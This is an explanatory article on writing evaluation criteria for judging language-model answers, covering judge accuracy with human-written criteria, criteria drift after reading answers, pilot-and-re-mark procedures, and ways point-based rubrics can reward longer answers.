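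| Judge | No criteria | Judge's own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Without criteria, DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Their own criteria helped somewhat, and the human criteria helped far more. With only two criteria drawn at random from the human lists, Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4%, well above its score with a full list of its own.

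Three of the five automatic methods that Zhang and colleagues examined produced 13 to 15 criteria on average, so their lists weren't too short, but they covered only 40% to 54% of the human criteria. Around 70% of the models' criteria matched none of the human ones. In one example, the user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" and gave no interest rate. The human criteria required the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's criteria checked the arithmetic, so they favoured an answer that assumed 3% and calculated a total.

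This is strong evidence that good criteria can help a judge reject a misleading answer, but it is limited evidence about length. Zhang and colleagues selected many pairs because the worse answer was longer or better presented, so anything that draws attention away from presentation will help a judge on these pairs. They don't give separate results for the pairs they chose for length. The human-written lists also went through several rounds of review, which a single rater with ten minutes can't match, and a human rater might ignore a list that a model follows.

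### What changes after reading

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, watched people write criteria before and after reading answers. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users who had received help from a dietitian or tutor. Each person worked through three requests in one subject. The nutrition requests were about breakfast cereal, Crohn's disease and weight loss, and the mathematics requests were for a hint, feedback on a mistake and an explanation of a concept.

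Participants spent about 10 minutes on each request writing criteria from the prompt alone. They then read three answers, from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and spent about 15 minutes revising their criteria or adding new ones.

The experts began with content. One dietitian specified that a recommended cereal should have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and for protein. Lay users paid more attention to layout and plain language from the start. After reading, the experts wrote many more criteria about presentation. These are averages per expert, calculated from the counts that Szymanski and colleagues published for each theme. The "after" columns count criteria that the experts added or revised:

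| Subject of the criteria | Dietitians, before | Dietitians, after | Teachers, before | Teachers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of understanding | 0 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Encouragement and praise | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Everything else | 22.0 | 19.0 | 13.4 | 14.0 |

None of the ten experts wrote a criterion about formatting until they had seen formatted answers. One dietitian then asked for a bulleted list of foods under the recommendations. Another read an answer that opened by calling a cereal a poor choice, and added a criterion that an answer should give its verdict "right away". A teacher who had read an encouraging answer wrote that a good answer "should affirm correct student thinking".

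Some of these criteria are sensible, but they came from the answers being marked. A rater who comes to like headings and bulleted lists from reading long answers, and then marks those answers on them, gives credit for features that a short answer often doesn't need. Szymanski and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a model fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. They leave open how much of the change was real improvement and how much was a reaction to those particular answers.

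Experts also found criteria they had missed when they read the answers. One answer on weight loss recommended diets that a dietitian considered potentially harmful, so she added a criterion ruling out the paleo diet and carb cycling. Another dietitian asked for opinionated text to be removed. These criteria concern the asker's welfare, and someone who had seen only the prompt could easily have overlooked them.

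Reading the answers didn't always make people want more, either. After a long passage on the discriminant, the part of the quadratic formula that shows how many real solutions an equation has, one teacher wrote, "Should not describe what the discriminant does". Another, marking a hint for a student, wanted the answer to stop after the first step. But a third asked for more after reading the answers, including the implications of the discriminant. So reading the same set of answers can lead one expert to want a shorter answer and another to want a longer one.

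The study has no comparison group, and people who spent another 15 minutes thinking without reading anything might also have added criteria about layout. With ten experts, a few talkative participants could move the averages. Nobody scored answers with the two sets of criteria, so the study can't show which set leads to better judgements. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any output, as teachers are advised to do before marking, and return afterwards to look for errors and omissions.

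### Criteria drift

A fixed list of criteria will keep its mistakes even if reading answers reveals real gaps in it. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* They argue that the problem can't be avoided because people need criteria to grade answers but work out their criteria by grading. They conclude that it is "impossible to completely determine evaluation criteria" before people judge outputs.

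The evidence comes from nine professionals who build products with language models. They used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and turns them into automatic checks. In the standard task, a model had to extract up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence. Participants had up to 40 minutes to grade outputs and settle on a set of checks.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often that happened, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. A third participant had trouble with hashtags. The prompt included an instruction not to extract them, but some outputs dropped the symbol and listed "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike". The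 participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

The hashtag case supports advance criteria more than it might seem to, because the ambiguity was already in the prompt and a rater who had written a note on borderline cases might have noticed it. Still, most of the participants missed the ambiguity despite being experienced, which is fair evidence that people overlook such ambiguities in practice.

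Whether to relax the rule on proper nouns should depend on what the ratings are for. If they are meant to show whether an output does what the user asked, the requirement shouldn't be lowered just because models often fail it. If they are meant to pick the best of several flawed outputs, a rule that nearly all of them break is useless, and "most" may be the better standard. A rater who decides this halfway through, with a favourite already in mind, can easily relax the one criterion that the favourite fails.

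A study of nine people in 40 minutes can't establish that something is "impossible." Shankar and colleagues expect that more time wouldn't help, because the criteria were adapting to the outputs, but the study didn't test this or whether the later criteria were better than the earlier ones. Participants had to write one set of checks for 100 outputs, which leaves far more room for surprises than comparing two answers to a question about boiling water.

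### Drafting, piloting and re-marking

A rater can refine the criteria on a few pilot answers that are never scored. This keeps most of the benefit of reading answers without letting the scored answers set the standard. The rater drafts criteria from the question, tries them on the pilot answers, revises the list and then freezes it. If a criterion still has to change later, the rater marks every answer against the new version, including those already scored.

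Each part of this procedure has some precedent. Zhang and colleagues had their annotators write criteria from the instruction alone and then check the lists against other models' answers, which produced the human criteria that helped the judges so much. Shankar and colleagues point out that teachers often update a marking scheme as they discover common errors and then regrade. One of their participants said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. A study comparing this procedure with a list that nobody revises is still missing.

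A pilot is more likely to catch common problems than rare ones. If a problem affects one answer in ten, a pilot of five answers has a 41% chance of including it, and a pilot of 20 has an 88% chance. If it affects one answer in fifty, a pilot of 20 has only a 33% chance. Re-marking is a normal part of the method because some problems will appear only after the pilot.

Re-marking answers takes less work than it sounds if only one criterion has changed. Suppose a rater has marked 150 answers against eight criteria and then finds that one criterion is ambiguous. Marking every answer on all eight again would take 1,200 checks, but applying the reworded criterion takes only 150. The rater should settle on the new wording before looking at how it affects the totals. Re-marking also removes the need to do what one of Shankar and colleagues' participants did twice, which was to give a bad grade to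 an output they did not think was bad, just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

The pilot can also introduce the bias it is meant to prevent. If every pilot answer is long and full of headings, the rater may come to expect headings, as the dietitians and teachers did. The pilot should include at least one short answer, and preferably also a long one with a known gap. A useful rule is to add a criterion only if the rater can justify it from the question and the asker's purpose, without pointing to an answer that meets it. This rule allows the ban on harmful diets but usually excludes a demand for bullet points.

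A pilot is worth running for a question that people will use hundreds of times. It might double the reading for a single comparison between two answers, so a rater could reasonably skip it and just note any change to the saved list and the reason for it.

### How a list can reward length

Even if a rater writes the whole list of criteria in advance, scoring by adding up points can favour long answers. The more useful but optional elements the list contains, the more easily an answer can make up for missing a required one, even when each optional element carries few points.

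The automatic method in *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) gives critical criteria a weight of 5 and minor ones a weight of 1. For the boiling-water question, three critical criteria are worth 15 points, and six minor ones, on details like cooking times and the names of high-altitude cities, add 6. A complete answer with no extras scores 15 out of 21 (71%), while an answer that leaves out vapour pressure but includes all six extras scores 16 (76%).

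Lists of criteria tend to grow because it is always possible to think of something else worth including. In Rubricon, a model writes an answer that meets every criterion so far, a second reviewer looks for missing information, and relevant omissions become new criteria. The first round of additions increased the average list from 20.6 criteria to 31.0, and a pruning step then cut it to 26.7. On consumer questions about topics like shopping and food, the final lists averaged 25 criteria, compared with 7.4 for the experts' own lists.

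Tkachenko and colleagues say a list should have no more criteria than it needs, and their results support this. Pooling five draft lists gave about 103 criteria per question, but the pooled lists' rankings of answers correlated less with the experts' rankings (0.402) than those of the refined lists, which had about 32 criteria (0.428). They didn't test whether any of their lists favoured longer answers, so that risk is inferred from how the scoring works.

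Experts' lists can also require more than the asker needs. One HealthBench question comes from someone whose friend ate peanuts and now has a swollen throat and trouble breathing. The user asks whether to "just take over the counter meds or what". Two of the answers in Tkachenko and colleagues' example say to call an ambulance immediately, use an EpiPen if there is one, and not rely on over-the-counter medicine. The first, at about 110 words, scored 21% on the physicians' list, and the second, at about 150 words, scored 34%.

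The longer answer may deserve its higher score, since it also covers how the friend should sit and mentions CPR. But both answers scored poorly even though they contain what the person most urgently needs. Deductions may explain some of the low scores. Tkachenko and colleagues also found that HealthBench's human-written answers don't score highly on its own lists. As in ClinConsensus, a low score doesn't necessarily mean that an answer is incomplete.

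A pass rule prevents useful elements from deciding the result in this way, but a single badly chosen required criterion can fail a good answer. Sorting criteria correctly into required and useful therefore matters much more, and experts don't always get it right. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared the weights in 48 expert-written lists for professional and computing tasks with a panel's view of which criteria were essential. In 10 of the lists, the heavier weights tended to be on the less essential criteria. The panel consisted of five expert personas played by GPT-5.5, so this shows disagreement between the experts and a model, and the experts may sometimes have been right. A simple precaution is to have a second person mark each criterion as required or useful without seeing the weights.

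The wording of single criteria can favour length too:

| Criterion | Why a longer answer benefits | Better version | What the change costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mentions vapour pressure" | More text gives the words more chances to appear, whether or not they explain anything | "Says that water boils when its vapour pressure equals the surrounding pressure" | The rater must understand the explanation, and marking takes longer |
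| "Uses headings or bullet points" | A 35-word answer has nothing to divide up | "The reader can find the reason without searching for it" | Raters will disagree more often |
| "Discusses high-altitude cooking" and "Says that pasta takes longer" | One extra sentence earns credit twice | A single criterion for the effect on cooking | An answer can't earn credit for half the point |

Duplicate criteria are hard to remove automatically. When Tkachenko and colleagues asked models to find them, the stricter approach also removed distinct criteria, and the more cautious one left duplicates in. A person can spot duplicates among six criteria by eye, which is another reason to keep the list short.

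Even a carefully worded list of criteria doesn't discourage extra text unless that text is penalised. TREC and HealthBench Professional penalise length itself. Raters can instead write criteria, such as the teacher's rule about the discriminant, against particular kinds of unwanted material. This is fairer to long answers that deserve their length, but it works only for padding that someone anticipated.

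An answer can meet such negative criteria by saying nothing. A refusal to answer the question about the peanuts would satisfy "does not reassure the user that the situation can safely be managed at home". Rubricon's pruning step removed that criterion and several like it for this reason. Negative criteria do no harm in a list with a pass rule, because an empty answer still fails the required criteria.

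### What separate criteria miss

Marking an answer one criterion at a time can also miss how its parts work together. An answer might state all three facts about boiling water in different paragraphs and never connect them. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, deal with this by adding a score for the whole answer to the scores for its parts. Their method writes all its criteria from the prompt alone, and it uses ordinary computer code for anything that a program can count, such as a word limit. If the request has no such limit and the two scores have equal weight, the total is

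(score on the criteria + score for the whole answer) / 2

With the complete method, one model judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, improved from 66.3 to 78.1 on a standard test of how well judges recognise better answers. The largest gain, from 34.4 to 53.8, was on following precise instructions. A program that counts words is a good idea for human raters too, because when the asker wants fewer than 50 words, length is part of the request and there's no reason to estimate it by eye.

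The score for the whole answer is riskier with people, because it brings back the overall impression that advance criteria were supposed to limit. Suppose the long incomplete answer about boiling water meets two of three criteria (0.67) and makes an excellent impression (0.9), while the short complete one meets all three (1.0) but seems thin (0.5). Averaging the two scores makes the long answer win by 0.78 to 0.75. Raters can avoid this by using the overall impression only to choose between answers that have already passed, but they then lose a fine-grained ranking of the answers that failed.

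Pass-or-fail criteria don't decide between two answers that both pass. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, two answers about drinking water met every criterion, and the model judge then preferred one because it "aligns more with healthy hydration practices", which wasn't one of the criteria. Human raters may well do the same, and length is an easy reason to choose. A rule favoring the shorter answer would only replace one length bias with another. It is safer to compare the answers on the useful elements and unwanted material that the rater listed beforehand, and to allow a tie if that comparison doesn't separate them.
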